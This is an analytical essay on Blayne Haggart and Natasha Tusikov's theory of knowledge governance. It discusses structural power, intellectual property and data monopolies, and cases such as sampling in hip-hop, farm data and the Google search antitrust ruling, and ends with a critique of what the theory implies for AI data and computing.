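# Blayne Haggart's theory of knowledge governance and knowledge monopolies

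## The theory of power behind Haggart's work

Blayne Haggart is a political scientist at Brock University in Canada who studies how governments and companies control knowledge and what they gain from it. Most of his work concerns two kinds of knowledge, data and intellectual property (IP). IP consists of the patents, copyrights and trademarks that give an owner legal control over an invention, a creative work or a name. He calls his subject knowledge governance, which means making and enforcing formal and informal rules on what counts as knowledge and who may create, share and use it. His main claim is that control over knowledge has become a leading source of economic and political power, as control over factories or credit was in earlier decades.

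Before finishing his doctorate, Haggart worked as a reporter and editor, and as an economist in the research service of Canada's Library of Parliament, according to his Brock University staff profile, *Blayne Haggart*. He now chairs Brock's political science department and is a senior fellow at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario. His first book, *Copyfight* (2014), covered the global politics of digital copyright reform. The theory took shape in papers from 2017 and 2019, and Haggart and Tusikov (2023) set it out in full in *The New Knowledge*. Natasha Tusikov, a regulatory scholar at York University in Toronto, is an equal author of the book.

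The book belongs to international political economy (IPE), the field that studies how politics and economics interact across borders and who holds power as a result. Haggart (2017), in *Incorporating the Study of Knowledge into the IPE Mainstream*, wrote that the treatment of knowledge as a source of power was "potentially" a key blind spot in the field. Haggart (2019), in *Taking Knowledge Seriously*, repeated the sentence without "potentially". Both papers apply the idea to trade agreements, chiefly the Trans-Pacific Partnership among countries around the Pacific, where Haggart finds power relations and economic effects that a reader interested only in trade would miss. Haggart, Henne and Tusikov (2019), in *Introduction*, wrote that scholars tended to study IP, surveillance and the conversion of daily life into data separately, and so missed what the three had in common. Haggart and Tusikov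 acknowledge that communication scholars and IP specialists had already studied much of this, and they add a framework that connects it.

### Structural power and its four sources

Haggart takes his idea of power from Susan Strange (1923–1998), a British scholar and one of the founders of international political economy (IPE). Strange distinguished two kinds of power. Relational power is the ability to make someone do what they otherwise would not, as a robber with a gun or a conquering army can. Structural power is the ability to set the conditions under which others act, or in her words "the power to decide how things shall be done". An actor that can write rules that favour its own strengths has a large advantage before any bargaining starts and may never need to threaten anybody.

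Companies and other organizations can hold structural power, as states do. The International Olympic Committee, for example, sets terms for athletes and for any city that wants to host the Games, but its power affects few other people. Strange looked for the sources of structural power that affect everyone, and she identified four. Security is the power to provide or withhold physical protection. Production is the power to decide what gets made and by whom. Finance is the power to grant or refuse credit. Knowledge covers what a society believes and knows, and who may pass it on to whom.

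Strange declined to rank the four structures, unlike Marxists, who put production first, and realists, the school of international relations that starts from states and force, who put security first. She argued that the four depend on one another. An army needs intelligence reports, factories to arm it and money to pay for it, and each of the other three structures depends on the rest in a similar way. History and political struggle therefore determine which one leads at a given time. During the Second World War, the needs of war drove private industry. From the 1980s finance took the lead, and companies increasingly ran themselves for shareholder value.

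Haggart and Tusikov use the carmaker General Motors to show how a shift from finance to knowledge as the leading source of power looks within one company. In 2004 its financing business, which sold mortgages and insurance as well as car loans, brought in 66 percent of its profits, by the sociologist Donald Tomaskovic-Devey's count. In 2017 the company spent three months logging the radio listening of about 90,000 drivers in Los Angeles and Chicago, minute by minute, which gave it data it could in principle sell to advertisers. Carmakers have always used knowledge, in patents and in research, but Haggart and Tusikov argue that it has gone from being a means of making something else to being a company's goal.

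Strange's definition of the knowledge structure combines two powers, and much of Haggart's theoretical work separates them. The first is the power to regulate knowledge by controlling who may create, spread and use it. This works much like power in the other three structures. A patent holder can grant or refuse the use of a drug formula, as a bank can grant or refuse a loan. The second is the power to legitimate knowledge by deciding whose expertise counts and what is accepted as true. If a city starts to trust a technology company's data analysts over its own urban planners, the analysts gain authority and the planners lose it, even though nobody's access to any document has changed.

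This second power has become more important in Haggart's later thinking. In *Strangely inspired* (2025), Haggart and Randall Germain, a political scientist at Carleton University in Ottawa, depart from Strange by giving knowledge a privileged place among the four structures. They argue that judgements about expertise spill over into finance, production and security in a way that a loan or a factory does not. This is a little inconsistent with the claim that no structure leads by nature. If legitimation underlies all authority, it did so in 1950 too, when people deferred to generals and industrialists, so it can't by itself show that knowledge has recently become more important. Haggart and Germain would have to reply that the content of legitimation has changed, and that authority now goes to those who hold knowledge as a commodity, in the form of data and IP.

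In their article, Haggart and Germain also respond to Strange's critics. Carla Norrlöf, who studies the power of currencies, objected that Strange never convincingly explained how the structures interact, and that her categories were hard to use in practice. In response, Haggart and Germain propose a procedure. The researcher finds the bargain that set the rules in some area, lists everyone with a stake in it, including those who were excluded, asks whose interests and which structure's logic prevailed, and then traces the effects on the other structures. This improves on a set of labels, though they describe their own trial of it, on finance since the 2008 crisis, as a roadmap rather than deep empirical research.

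Few others have taken up the framework. Haggart and Germain's research assistant searched for articles from 2000 to 2019 that mention Strange and found about 45 a year, most of which cite her only in passing. The exception was 2017, because of five articles in a special journal issue on the knowledge structure, which opens with Haggart's *Introduction to the Special Issue* (2017). The approach has some outside support. In a chapter of a volume that Haggart co-edited, Sara Bannerman and Angela Orasch compared several well-known theorists of the information society. They judged that those who, like Strange, looked at interacting structures of power had predicted better than those who looked mainly at the technology, who tended towards optimism.

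### Information, knowledge and rules

To explain how anyone can have power over what counts as knowledge, Haggart and Tusikov distinguish knowledge from information in a way that departs from ordinary usage. They define information as reality, whether or not anyone observes it, and knowledge as a human interpretation of that reality, which is always partial. Their example of information is a heartbeat, which occurs whether or not anyone pays attention. When somebody counts the beats per minute, the count is data, which is already knowledge because a person chose to measure this and leave out nearly everything else about the heart. How the count is then used depends on the society. A doctor may use it to treat the patient, or a fitness company may sell it to an insurer looking for people to turn down.

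Christopher May, who also works in IPE, instead treats data as a raw material from which people make knowledge. Haggart and Tusikov respond that no data is raw, because someone must first decide what to record. They cite a hiring algorithm that Amazon found in 2015 to be marking down women. The company had trained it on past applications, most of them from men. Amazon corrected for that but could not rule out that the program would discriminate in other ways, and eventually dropped it. Haggart and Tusikov conclude that more data will not cure bias, because measuring anything involves choosing what to record.

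That seems right about the choice of what to measure, but the measurements themselves aren't arbitrary. Once people have agreed what a heartbeat is, a count of 70 is either correct or incorrect. Haggart and Tusikov don't need to claim that measurements are arbitrary. They offer the distinction as a starting point for thinking about policy, and they know that philosophers will object to it.

If people must decide what counts as knowledge, rules come with it from the start. Haggart and Tusikov therefore reject the old internet slogan that "information wants to be free." Economists often describe ideas as goods that many people can use at once without using them up, and that are hard to keep from others. On that view, IP law artificially restricts something naturally open. Haggart and Tusikov reply that if lawmakers abolished IP law, other rules would remain, such as grammar, taboos, the norm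 among comedians against copying someone's act, and the custodianship of sacred knowledge in Indigenous communities. Even a website with almost no rules on speech determines who gets to talk, because it leaves harassers free to drive other people off.

Interpreted this broadly, the statement that there are always rules is close to true by definition. It leads to a more substantive claim, that any set of rules favours some people and some kinds of knowledge over others. A debate about "regulation or freedom" is therefore a debate about which rules to have and who benefits from them.

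### The price of a sample

Hip-hop is the worked example. In the late 1980s, groups such as Public Enemy, De La Soul and the Beastie Boys built albums out of hundreds of snippets of other people's records. Court cases in the early 1990s established that musicians needed permission for samples, which often meant two licences, one for the recording and one for the underlying composition. In *Creative License*, McLeod and DiCola calculated what the classic albums would have cost under the later rules. For the Beastie Boys, Haggart and Tusikov report the result as a loss of US$4.47 on every copy and a total loss of US$19.8 million.

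Those two figures are inconsistent. At $4.47 a copy, a loss of $19.8 million implies sales of about 4.4 million, but Kembrew McLeod put the sales of the Beastie Boys' *Paul's Boutique* at about 2.5 million in remarks quoted in Techdirt's *How Copyright Law Makes Sample-Based Music Impossibly Expensive*. In *A Call For Change in Copyright Law*, Willey (2014) gives $4.47 as the loss per copy for Public Enemy's *Fear of a Black Planet* and $7.87 for *Paul's Boutique*. Over 2.5 million copies, $7.87 comes to $19.7 million, which is close to the total. The error doesn't weaken the argument, because the true loss per copy is larger. These losses are estimates that assume the label buys the licences before release, and no label would knowingly have released a record on those terms.

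The music changed as a result. Chuck D of Public Enemy has said that the group had to change its whole style by 1991. Dr. Dre and others hired players to re-record a groove in the studio, so that they needed to license only the composition. Copyright made music built from many samples ruinously expensive and made other kinds, with a single sample or a live band, relatively more attractive, though Haggart and Tusikov are careful not to say that it killed creativity. The owners of old recordings, usually record labels, gained a source of income and a veto. Artists who worked in collage lost out, particularly African American musicians, since borrowing and reworking has a long history in their music. The case illustrates the theory unusually well because the rules changed within a few years and the records from before and after can be compared.

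### The information-imperium state

Strange's framework can describe a world in which knowledge has become the dominant structure, but it does not explain how one structure overtakes another. To explain this, Haggart and Tusikov turn to Robert W. Cox, a Canadian IPE scholar. Cox started by observing that neither the state nor business is a single actor. A government with a powerful environment ministry behaves differently from one that listens to the economists in its natural resources ministry. Companies have different goals depending on how they make money, and they seek out the parts of the state that share those goals. When such an alliance lasts and its members work towards shared goals, Cox calls it a state-society complex. If it is successful enough, the rest of society comes to regard its goals as common sense.

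Haggart and Tusikov call the present version the information-imperium state, the alliance of state and private actors that dominates a society organised around control of knowledge. The name can mislead because this "state" includes companies. They use "imperium" to convey that control over knowledge is a form of rule. The clearest case is the United States, where government investment and large contracts tie technology companies to public agencies, and the agencies depend on the companies' products.

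On their account, three American events brought it about. The earliest began in the 1970s, when drug companies and other industries that depended on patents and copyrights lobbied the US government to make IP part of trade policy. Policymakers, worried about competition from Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, agreed. They offered other countries access to the American market in return for stronger IP laws, and threatened to limit that access if they refused. The campaign led to the 1995 Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS), which the United States made a condition of its support for the new World Trade Organization (WTO). TRIPS set a minimum level of IP protection for all members, with some exceptions for health and for poorer countries. Unlike earlier IP treaties, it had effective enforcement, because a government could take another to the WTO's dispute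 system for breaking it.

The next step was the decision in the 1990s to commercialise the internet, which had until then been largely a non-profit academic network. Companies took over work that had belonged to public institutions or to private life. Google began organising information, as libraries had, and Facebook began hosting and policing people's conversations. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American government took up mass surveillance, abandoning a long-standing liberal norm against watching everyone. With that norm gone, Google and later much of the commercial internet took up mass surveillance too.

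The order of events matters to Haggart because he wants to show that technology did not cause the shift. In Brock University's *Changing knowledge governance shapes society, economy, says Brock expert* (2023), he says that the shift predates the mainstream internet and first appeared in a big way with patents on life-saving drugs. The TRIPS part of his account is strong, because the lobbyists, the threats and the treaty are all on record and several scholars had already documented them. The surveillance part is weaker. Haggart and Tusikov think the present data economy would probably not have emerged without the reaction to the 2001 terrorist attacks, but they also argue that companies have their own commercial reasons to collect all the data they can. It is hard to see why companies would have waited for an attack to act on those reasons.

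They mention a further cause that is awkward for the theory. After the 2008 financial crisis, investors with a lot of money and few good places to put it invested heavily in technology companies, hoping for monopoly profits. If they are right, finance was part of the cause.

### Growth or dominance

Haggart and Tusikov offer striking statistics for the rise of knowledge, though none is recent enough to describe the economy of 2026. Intangible assets made up between 50 and 84 percent of the market value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, according to sources from 2015 and 2016. The consulting firm McKinsey estimated that cross-border data flows grew 45-fold between 2005 and 2016. In 2019, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, put the contribution of data transfers to the world economy at US$2.8 trillion, or 3.5 percent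 of global output.

Newer figures of the same kind would not settle much, though. The range of 50 to 84 percent suggests that the answer depends heavily on the method, and "intangible" covers more than patents and data, including brand names. Data flows are measured by volume, and a film streamed across a border uses far more data than the design of a new drug. Even a 45-fold increase does not show who has structural power, meaning who sets the rules for whom.

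Haggart and Tusikov report that finance accounted for 66 percent of General Motors' profits in the age of finance. For the age of data, they cite a partnership on self-driving cars and a three-month radio trial, and they call the listening data a potential source of revenue. These examples are evidence of what the company hoped to gain from data rather than of profits it had made.

Better evidence would come from conflicts in which those who control knowledge prevailed over other powerful interests. TRIPS qualifies, since a handful of IP industries got their demands made a condition of WTO membership. Other cases are harder to judge, such as the sharp restrictions the United States placed on China's access to advanced semiconductors in October 2022. Haggart and Tusikov read this as a state using its control over knowledge to hold down a rival. A realist would call it a security decision,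 made despite the harm to American companies that wanted to keep selling chips. The theory as it stands offers no way to choose between these two readings.

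## How control over knowledge becomes monopoly

Control over knowledge gives a company power only if other people need that knowledge and can't easily get it elsewhere. A knowledge monopoly is exclusive or near-exclusive control of such knowledge, which lets the holder charge for access or refuse it. Haggart and Tusikov mostly write about control, rents and feudalism rather than knowledge monopolies, and they use the term "data monopolies" when the knowledge is data.

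The older phrase, "monopolies of knowledge", comes from Harold Innis, a Canadian economic historian who used it around 1950 in writing about communication media. Priests who could read a difficult script, or monasteries that controlled parchment and the copying of books, decided what a society remembered until a cheaper medium such as paper undercut them. The Italian economist Ugo Pagano's idea of "intellectual monopoly capitalism" is closer to Haggart's. He uses the term for an economy in which legal monopolies over knowledge make up much of what companies own and leave others with fewer investments worth making. Safadi and Watson use "knowledge monopolies" for digital platforms that require participants to hand over data and then draw knowledge from it that no participant can see.

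Haggart and Tusikov explain over several chapters how control over knowledge becomes monopoly, and farming illustrates most of their account. Climate FieldView is a digital farming service that Monsanto developed and that Bayer, the German seed and chemicals company, acquired when it bought Monsanto in 2018. A device plugged into a planter or combine harvester records what the machine does at each spot in a field, and software turns the records into maps and planting advice. Haggart and Tusikov describe a similar business at the tractor maker John Deere, which collects data from sensors on farmers' machines and sells farmers information about their soil and harvests.

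### Turning experience into a product

The process starts when someone turns knowledge into something to sell. The economic historian Karl Polanyi used the term "fictitious commodity" for something people buy and sell that was not made for sale, such as labour, which is human activity, or land, which is part of nature. He warned that a society that treats labour and land purely as goods will ruin them. Haggart and Tusikov extend the idea to IP and data. They accept that a thermostat has to measure a room's temperature to work, but object when the manufacturer reuses the readings for its own ends. Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research project, has said that technology companies often launch products "not for the revenue but for the data", and then make money from the data through a different product.

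Polanyi's category fits poorly when something is made for sale, such as a US$317 million Star Wars film or sensor readings that a company collects in order to sell them. Haggart and Tusikov sometimes use a looser test, that the thing has a purpose outside the market, but this is too broad because even bread would pass. The category works best for the activity that the data records. Farmers have long gathered observations about their own land, crops and livestock, and treated them as both inherited knowledge and a business secret, but they didn't farm in order to produce a data set. FieldView and its competitors record that experience, combine it with records from other farms and sell the result back as advice.

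### Exclusive control

A company can charge for knowledge only if it can keep others from accessing it freely. IP law helps companies do this, and it also determines which knowledge can become property. Haggart and the legal scholar Miranda Forsyth have written about negotiators from Vanuatu who hoped that a copyright treaty with the United States would protect the bungee jump, which originated in their islands. American copyright law recognised no such right, so anyone could still copy the jump.

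Trade secrets, which are commercially valuable because nobody outside the company knows them, matter more for data companies than patents do. Haggart and Tusikov suggest that Google owes much of its value to a search engine protected as a trade secret. Companies also keep control through contracts and technical design. Users accept terms of service that few of them read, and a city that runs its services on one supplier's patented technology may find it too expensive to switch.

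Ciuriak (2026), in *The Economics of the Data-driven Economy and the Demand for Antitrust*, points out that nobody can exclusively own the data from a transaction, even in principle, because every transaction has at least two sides and each has a record of it. Companies capture data instead of buying it, and the largest keep theirs in private pools that never come to market. Bayer tells its customers that they own their farm data, but the data from one farm has little value alone. The valuable part is the pattern across thousands of farms, which Bayer holds.

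### Making new knowledge from old

Inventors and artists build on earlier work, so whoever controls the earlier work has some control over what comes next. Governments grant monopolies over knowledge to encourage people to produce more of it, but the monopolies restrict the supply of existing knowledge that people need to do so. The political scientists Bruce Doern and Markus Sharaput call this the production-dissemination paradox. The economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine argue that James Watt, for example, used his steam engine patent to block improvements by others for years.

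A modern company can build a patent thicket, a mass of overlapping patents around one technology, so that newcomers must buy licences or risk a ruinous lawsuit. The company can then charge rivals fees, slow them down or shut them out, much as record labels could after musicians began to need permission for samples.

A seed patent can stop farmers from making new seed from old. In 2013 the US Supreme Court sided with Monsanto against Vernon Bowman, an Indiana farmer who had grown successive soybean crops from grain containing the company's patented trait. Data can give companies similar control without a patent. A start-up that wants to write better planting software needs yield records from many farms over many seasons, which Bayer and John Deere already have. Companies can also use data against the people who supplied it. Amazon, for instance, has studied independent merchants' sales on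 its marketplace and then launched its own products to undercut them.

### Rents and markets that tip

Economists call the resulting income rent, meaning payment above what the holder could earn in a competitive market. To gauge its scale, Haggart and Tusikov rely on Herman Mark Schwartz, a scholar of international political economy who studies global value chains, in which nominally independent companies in different countries cooperate to make a product. For example, Nike designs shoes that other companies make. Without enforceable IP, those manufacturers could sell the same shoes themselves.

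Schwartz compares the arrangement to a franchise. The chip designer Qualcomm takes 5 percent of a smartphone's sale price as a royalty, Hilton takes 5 percent of a hotel's room revenue, and a fast-food chain takes about 6 percent of a restaurant's sales. He divides companies into three layers. Those at the top control IP, those in the middle own expensive plant or have know-how that is hard to copy, and those at the bottom compete on cheap labour. A farmer who plants patented seed on the advice of the seed company's software is rather like a franchisee, because the farmer pays for the land and machinery and bears the risk of a bad harvest.

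According to Schwartz, the companies at the top have little reason to spread their profits through wages or investment. Capital spending by the top American companies fell from 74.5 percent of gross profits in 1961–1965 to 45.8 percent in 2014–2018, as IP-intensive companies took a growing share of those profits. The top listed companies' share of employment fell from 55.0 to 44.2 percent. The gap between countries is much wider. Industrial countries received US$323 billion in IP payments in 2016, while low- and middle-income countries received US$3 billion.

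These figures fit the theory, but they don't isolate the effect of IP. A company that moves money from factories into research can show falling capital spending even if it invests as much as before, depending on how its accounts treat research. The international figures also don't reliably show which countries must stay at the bottom. China raised its share of the world's income from intangible assets from 6 percent in 2000 to more than 19 percent in 2019, under much the same global rules.

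Data adds another route to concentration. Ciuriak lists reasons a market for data-driven services tends to end with one or two winners. Collecting and sorting data costs a great deal at the start, data sets are more valuable when combined, and many services attract users because they already have users. The company with the most data also knows things that its customers and competitors don't. A better service then brings in more users, who supply more data.

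Farm data has not become a monopoly so far. Bayer and John Deere both sell digital services. When the European Commission approved Bayer's purchase of Monsanto in 2018, it required Bayer to license its digital farming products to a competitor, BASF. That condition shows that the Commission took the danger of monopoly seriously and that a regulator can act early.

### Setting rules for others

A company that everybody in a market depends on can begin to decide how the market works. Haggart and Tusikov call this structural power, and it often takes the form of a standard. Tencent introduced WeChat Pay in 2013, and within two years it had become a standard way to pay in China. Uber has sometimes used its software to hide the fare for each trip from drivers, which makes it harder for them to judge whether the work is worth taking.

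Airbnb's dealings with cities show how withholding data can weaken a public rule. A city that limits short-term rentals needs to know which homes people are renting out, and Airbnb has the best records. In 2018 New York City passed a law requiring booking platforms to report hosts' names and addresses every month. Airbnb sued, and a federal judge blocked the law in January 2019. For a time, the city's ability to enforce its own housing law depended largely on a private company.

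Airbnb settled in 2020 and agreed to provide data on many of its listings, and in 2023 the city began to bar platforms from processing bookings for unregistered hosts. Short-term listings fell steeply. Airbnb's power depended on what courts and legislators would tolerate, which is compatible with Strange's view of power and shows that cities are not helpless. Governments can also withhold data. Haggart and Tusikov describe how British Columbia, citing privacy law, refused to give Indigenous leaders detailed Covid-19 case data for their own territories, which the leaders wanted for deciding on stay-at-home orders.

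In farming, the rule-setting is less visible. FieldView's owner also sells seed and pesticides, so it has an interest in what the software advises farmers to plant. If farmers, lenders and insurers come to trust the software over a farmer's own judgement, the company gains authority over what counts as good farming. Haggart and Tusikov argue that farmers lose autonomy as these companies gain control of agricultural data. Proving this would require evidence that farmers follow the advice when they would otherwise have done something different.

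### Surveillance, and the dispute with Zuboff

Data must be recorded before anyone can sell it, so companies have a standing reason to watch more people and things. Because they can't know which data will prove valuable, they collect more than they need. Between 2007 and 2010, the cars that photographed streets for Google's maps also captured emails, text messages and passwords from household Wi-Fi networks. The US Federal Communications Commission described this as a deliberate software-design decision by Google engineers. Companies also have to watch people to enforce intellectual property rights. Monsanto could enforce its seed patents only by finding out who had saved seed, so it sent investigators.

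The best-known name for an economy of this kind is "surveillance capitalism", which Shoshana Zuboff of Harvard Business School popularised. In her account, companies take human experience as free raw material, turn it into predictions about behaviour and sell the predictions to businesses that want to influence what people do. Haggart and Tusikov borrow some of her analysis, including her description of Google Maps as a data-collection device that looks like a map, but they don't build their theory on her concept because of their premises.

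They regard surveillance as a normal part of any functioning society, which needs it to trace infections or run buses. They care about who does the watching and who benefits. Zuboff's label also leaves out much of what they want to explain, since the owner of a drug patent can collect rents without spying on patients. They treat the state as a partner in the system, with its own demand for data.

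Zuboff differs most sharply from Haggart and Tusikov on prediction. Her most alarming claims require companies to be good at forecasting and steering behaviour, but Haggart and Tusikov think companies overstate this ability. They attribute the overstatement to dataism, José van Dijck's term for the belief that data is an objective and superior form of knowledge. On this view, critics who accept the companies' claims in order to condemn them help to spread the belief. Zuboff's economic argument could survive this criticism, because advertisers will pay for targeting that is only slightly better than guesswork. A company can therefore make a fortune from surveillance without being able to control what people think or do.

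### The ruling against Google

The most detailed test of the mechanism so far is an American court case, in which Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general web search and in the text advertisements shown with search results. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) quotes the court's findings at length, though it presents only one side's argument.

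In 2021 Google paid US$26.3 billion to browser companies, phone makers and wireless carriers to make Google the default search engine on their products. About half of American searches went through these defaults, and few users changed them. Google used records of what people typed and clicked in each search to improve its results. Better results brought in more users and advertising money, and Google spent some of that money on the next round of contracts.

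Google trained one part of its ranking system on 13 months of user data, and Microsoft would have needed more than 17 years to collect as much. Neeva, a start-up led by a former Google executive, built its own index and could answer 60 percent of queries itself, but closed its search engine within four years. The judge found that the contracts kept widening a "data moat" between Google and its rivals.

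In a newspaper article excerpted in Brock University's *Blayne Haggart discusses a U.S. court's monopoly ruling against Google*, Haggart wrote that the ruling confirmed what scholars of platforms had always assumed, that the desire and ability to monopolise markets largely define a platform. He also thought it "fully vindicates" the Canadian government's approach to regulating online culture, news and harmful content, and that Ottawa had perhaps not gone far enough.

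Both conclusions go further than the ruling. Mehta judged one company's contracts in two markets and explicitly distinguished excluding rivals from growing through a better product. He did not find that platforms monopolise by nature. His finding about payments for preset search engines is little help in judging whether Canada has good rules for streaming services or harmful posts. The ruling does support the narrower claim in Haggart and Tusikov's work that control over data can reinforce itself once something keeps rivals from collecting their own.

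Mehta's remedies, issued in September 2025, require Google to give rivals certain data from its search index and from users' interactions with it, according to PC Gamer's *People use Google because they want to, not because they're forced to*. Google must also syndicate search results and advertisements to rivals, who can show them to their own users. MediaPost's *Google Presses Judge To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate* reports that a technical committee will help implement the order, including its privacy protections, and that Google may not sign exclusive distribution contracts for six years. Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or to ban payments for preset placement.

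Haggart and Tusikov argued in 2023 that breaking up platforms would not be enough without rules on control over data. Judge Mehta instead regulated Google's data without breaking up the company. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, calls this too weak for the offence. He says the same of another judge's refusal in September 2026 to break up Google's advertising technology business. Vaheesan works at the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government in both cases.

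Both sides have appealed. Google argues that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", as quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The government wants the payment ban that Mehta refused, arguing that phone makers will keep choosing Google as long as it can pay them the most.

MLex (2026) reported that in May 2026 Mehta declined to suspend the data-sharing order during the appeal because sharing was still months away, but he required 45 days' notice before any rival gains access so that Google can ask again for a suspension. The two sides have asked the appeals court to hear them as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The appeal was therefore still undecided in early December.

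### How lasting is the advantage?

One objection to the whole account is that knowledge, unlike land or oil, can serve many users at once. Ciuriak notes that two companies can use the same data but can't burn the same barrel of oil. This weakens the case for calling data scarce, but a rival still can't copy the data unless the holder permits it or a court orders it. The objection does show that a remedy can take relatively little from a company, since Google keeps its own data after sharing it. Ciuriak argues that regulators can't split a data company as they once split Standard Oil without destroying its value. But much of that value comes from knowing what others don't, so sharing could reduce the company's profits while leaving the data as useful as before.

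Privacy is the harder problem with copying. Google has argued that the disclosures could expose its users, and Haggart and Tusikov unintentionally support this argument with several pages on research showing that analysts can often identify people in supposedly anonymous data sets, and that data tends to become less useful as it becomes more private. A remedy strong enough to help rivals may therefore carry risks for the people whose searches it covers.

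Another objection is that more data brings diminishing returns. The court's findings partly support this. Mehta found that even a small amount of additional data can meaningfully improve a search engine that has little, so a rival might not need 17 years' worth of searches to become good enough. But scale still matters for rare queries, because only an engine with an enormous number of users will see many of them.

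The sceptics' best evidence is a field experiment by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues, published as a working paper in 2025. The researchers paid American Google users to try Microsoft's Bing for two weeks, and about a third then preferred to keep it. They estimated that access to Google's click data would do little for Bing's market share. Habit and mistaken beliefs about quality may protect Google more than its data does. If so, the exclusive contracts are the main problem, and data sharing would help less than its supporters hope.

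Patents raise a different issue, because they expire and can reward invention. When the economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed American manufacturers in the 1980s, drug companies reported that they would not have developed about 60 percent of their recent inventions without patent protection. Makers of cars and office equipment reported no such effect. Haggart and Tusikov cite the economic historian Petra Moser, who found that most innovations in countries with patent laws occurred outside the patent system, and that countries without such laws sometimes produced as many innovations of comparable quality. These findings are compatible if patents matter a lot for drugs, which are expensive to test and cheap to copy, and much less elsewhere. They count against general claims that IP only extracts rents or that invention depends on it.

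Expiry also does little to limit control over data. A patent normally lasts 20 years and requires the inventor to publish how the invention works, but a trade secret has no fixed term and requires no publication. A company can also keep adding to a private data set for as long as it has users.

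## What the theory says about AI

Haggart and Tusikov's theory leads to two separate arguments about artificial intelligence (AI). The first, about control, is that AI programs learn from data, so whoever holds the data has an advantage over everyone who doesn't. The second, about legitimacy, is that AI changes what a society accepts as knowledge and whom it treats as an expert. Both arguments are about who holds power over AI. The theory does not address whether AI systems could themselves escape human control, because it covers only power held by people and organizations.

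Haggart and Tusikov regard an algorithm as a set of rules that people wrote and a computer applies repeatedly. In December 2020, for example, Stanford's medical centre used one to decide which staff would get the first Covid-19 vaccines. It put administrators and doctors working from home ahead of nearly all frontline staff, and managers blamed "a very complex algorithm". Haggart and Tusikov reply that people had chosen what the formula would count. That is a fair answer about Stanford, but it fits large language models less well, because developers don't write a model's rules one by one and often learn what it can do only by testing it. The company is still responsible for the model, but that doesn't explain how the model will behave.

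### The data that rivals can't work around

The argument about control comes from Dan Ciuriak, a former deputy chief economist at Canada's foreign ministry. Machine learning programs find patterns in large numbers of examples, and they generally do better with more examples. In *Digital Trade*, Ciuriak (2018) compares this need for data with the older problem of patents. A competitor can read a patent and design something different that does the same job. Ciuriak writes that companies can get past patents, but "there is no way to work around lack of access to data".

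He places this in a longer history. Venice passed the first patent law in 1474 to attract inventors, who were rare and worked alone. After the Second World War, companies turned invention into an industry, with laboratories and large research budgets, and IP became the asset they competed for. In his account, machine learning turns learning into an industry, and data becomes the asset. Haggart and Tusikov give a similar reason for studying data and IP together.

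Ciuriak's main example is the self-driving car. The Chinese company Baidu offered to give away its driving software in exchange for the data the cars would generate, because Uber and Lyft already collected such data through their own businesses. Meanwhile, car-rental companies were lobbying governments to give them, rather than the carmakers, the data from rented vehicles.

Ciuriak cautioned that the argument "remains a hypothesis". His evidence was how much attention businesses gave to data, which shows what executives believed in 2018 but not whether they were right. The hypothesis is most plausible where data comes only from an activity that a few companies control, such as driving a fleet of cars or running sensors on tractors. It is less plausible for language models, because their developers trained them largely on books, computer code and web pages, much of which any well-funded company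 could collect.

### Open-weight models and the price of computing

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are months behind the leading closed models, according to a comparison by the AI researcher and author Sebastian Raschka (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, December 2026). This is the clearest evidence that lack of data is not an absolute barrier. If it were, the companies with the best language models should be pulling away from everyone else.

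Knowledge spreads between AI companies when researchers publish papers or change employers. It also spreads through distillation, in which developers train one model on the answers of another. Distillation lets a company that never had the original data benefit from a model trained on it, which is very nearly the workaround that Ciuriak thought impossible.

A barrier that competitors overcome within a year is much weaker than the one Ciuriak described. A lead of a few months can still be worth a lot of money, though. Open-weight models also depend on developers choosing to publish them, and they reveal little about their training data, which developers usually keep private.

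Computing looks like the more serious obstacle. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a securities filing that Fortune reported in November 2026. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate, though quarterly revenue had risen twelvefold in a year.

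Payments for data are tiny by comparison. Reuters reported in 2024 that Google would pay the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year for its users' posts. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books, about one six-hundredth of the company's later spending commitments. These prices understate what data is worth, because AI companies took most of their text without paying for it. Still, judging by these prices, few owners of text have been able to force an AI developer to pay a high price.

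In Strange's terms, the bottleneck seems to have moved towards production (chips, data centres and electricity) and finance (the investors and lenders who pay for them). Even Ciuriak's paper quotes advice to businesses that lists computing power beside data among their "extreme needs". This fits Strange's view that each structure depends on the others.

Strange's framework fits the new facts too easily, because it can explain either outcome. If data decides who wins, knowledge is the leading structure, and if computing decides, the structures depend on one another. Haggart and Tusikov make the bolder claim that knowledge has become the leading structure, and the cost of computing is evidence against it.

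They can reasonably reply that part of what an AI company pays for computing is rent on Nvidia's knowledge. Nvidia designs most of the chips that companies use to train AI, but it owns no chip factories. It controls designs and software, and manufacturers in Asia do the expensive physical work, much as Nike's suppliers make its shoes. The reply applies less to spending on buildings and power, and TSMC, the leading chip manufacturer, would be hard to replace.

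Cecilia Rikap, an economist at University College London, has a version of the theory that fits these facts better. In *Capitalism, Power and Innovation* (2021) she describes "intellectual monopolies", companies that stay ahead by continually absorbing knowledge that others help to produce. She and Bengt-Åke Lundvall found that large technology companies wrote many scientific papers with universities and other partners but shared ownership of very few patents. On this account, a company can publish a lot and still dominate. Amazon, Microsoft and Google can also rent out the computers that run other people's models, including open-weight ones.

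In a January 2025 report, US Federal Trade Commission staff described how money and computing reinforce each other in the partnerships between those three companies and the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic. The cloud companies invested billions of dollars, and the developers committed to spending much of it on their investors' cloud services. The investors also gained some rights to the developers' technology and revenue. A researcher who looked only at who holds data would miss most of this arrangement. Asking who set the terms of a bargain, as Strange did, is more useful here than Ciuriak's hypothesis.

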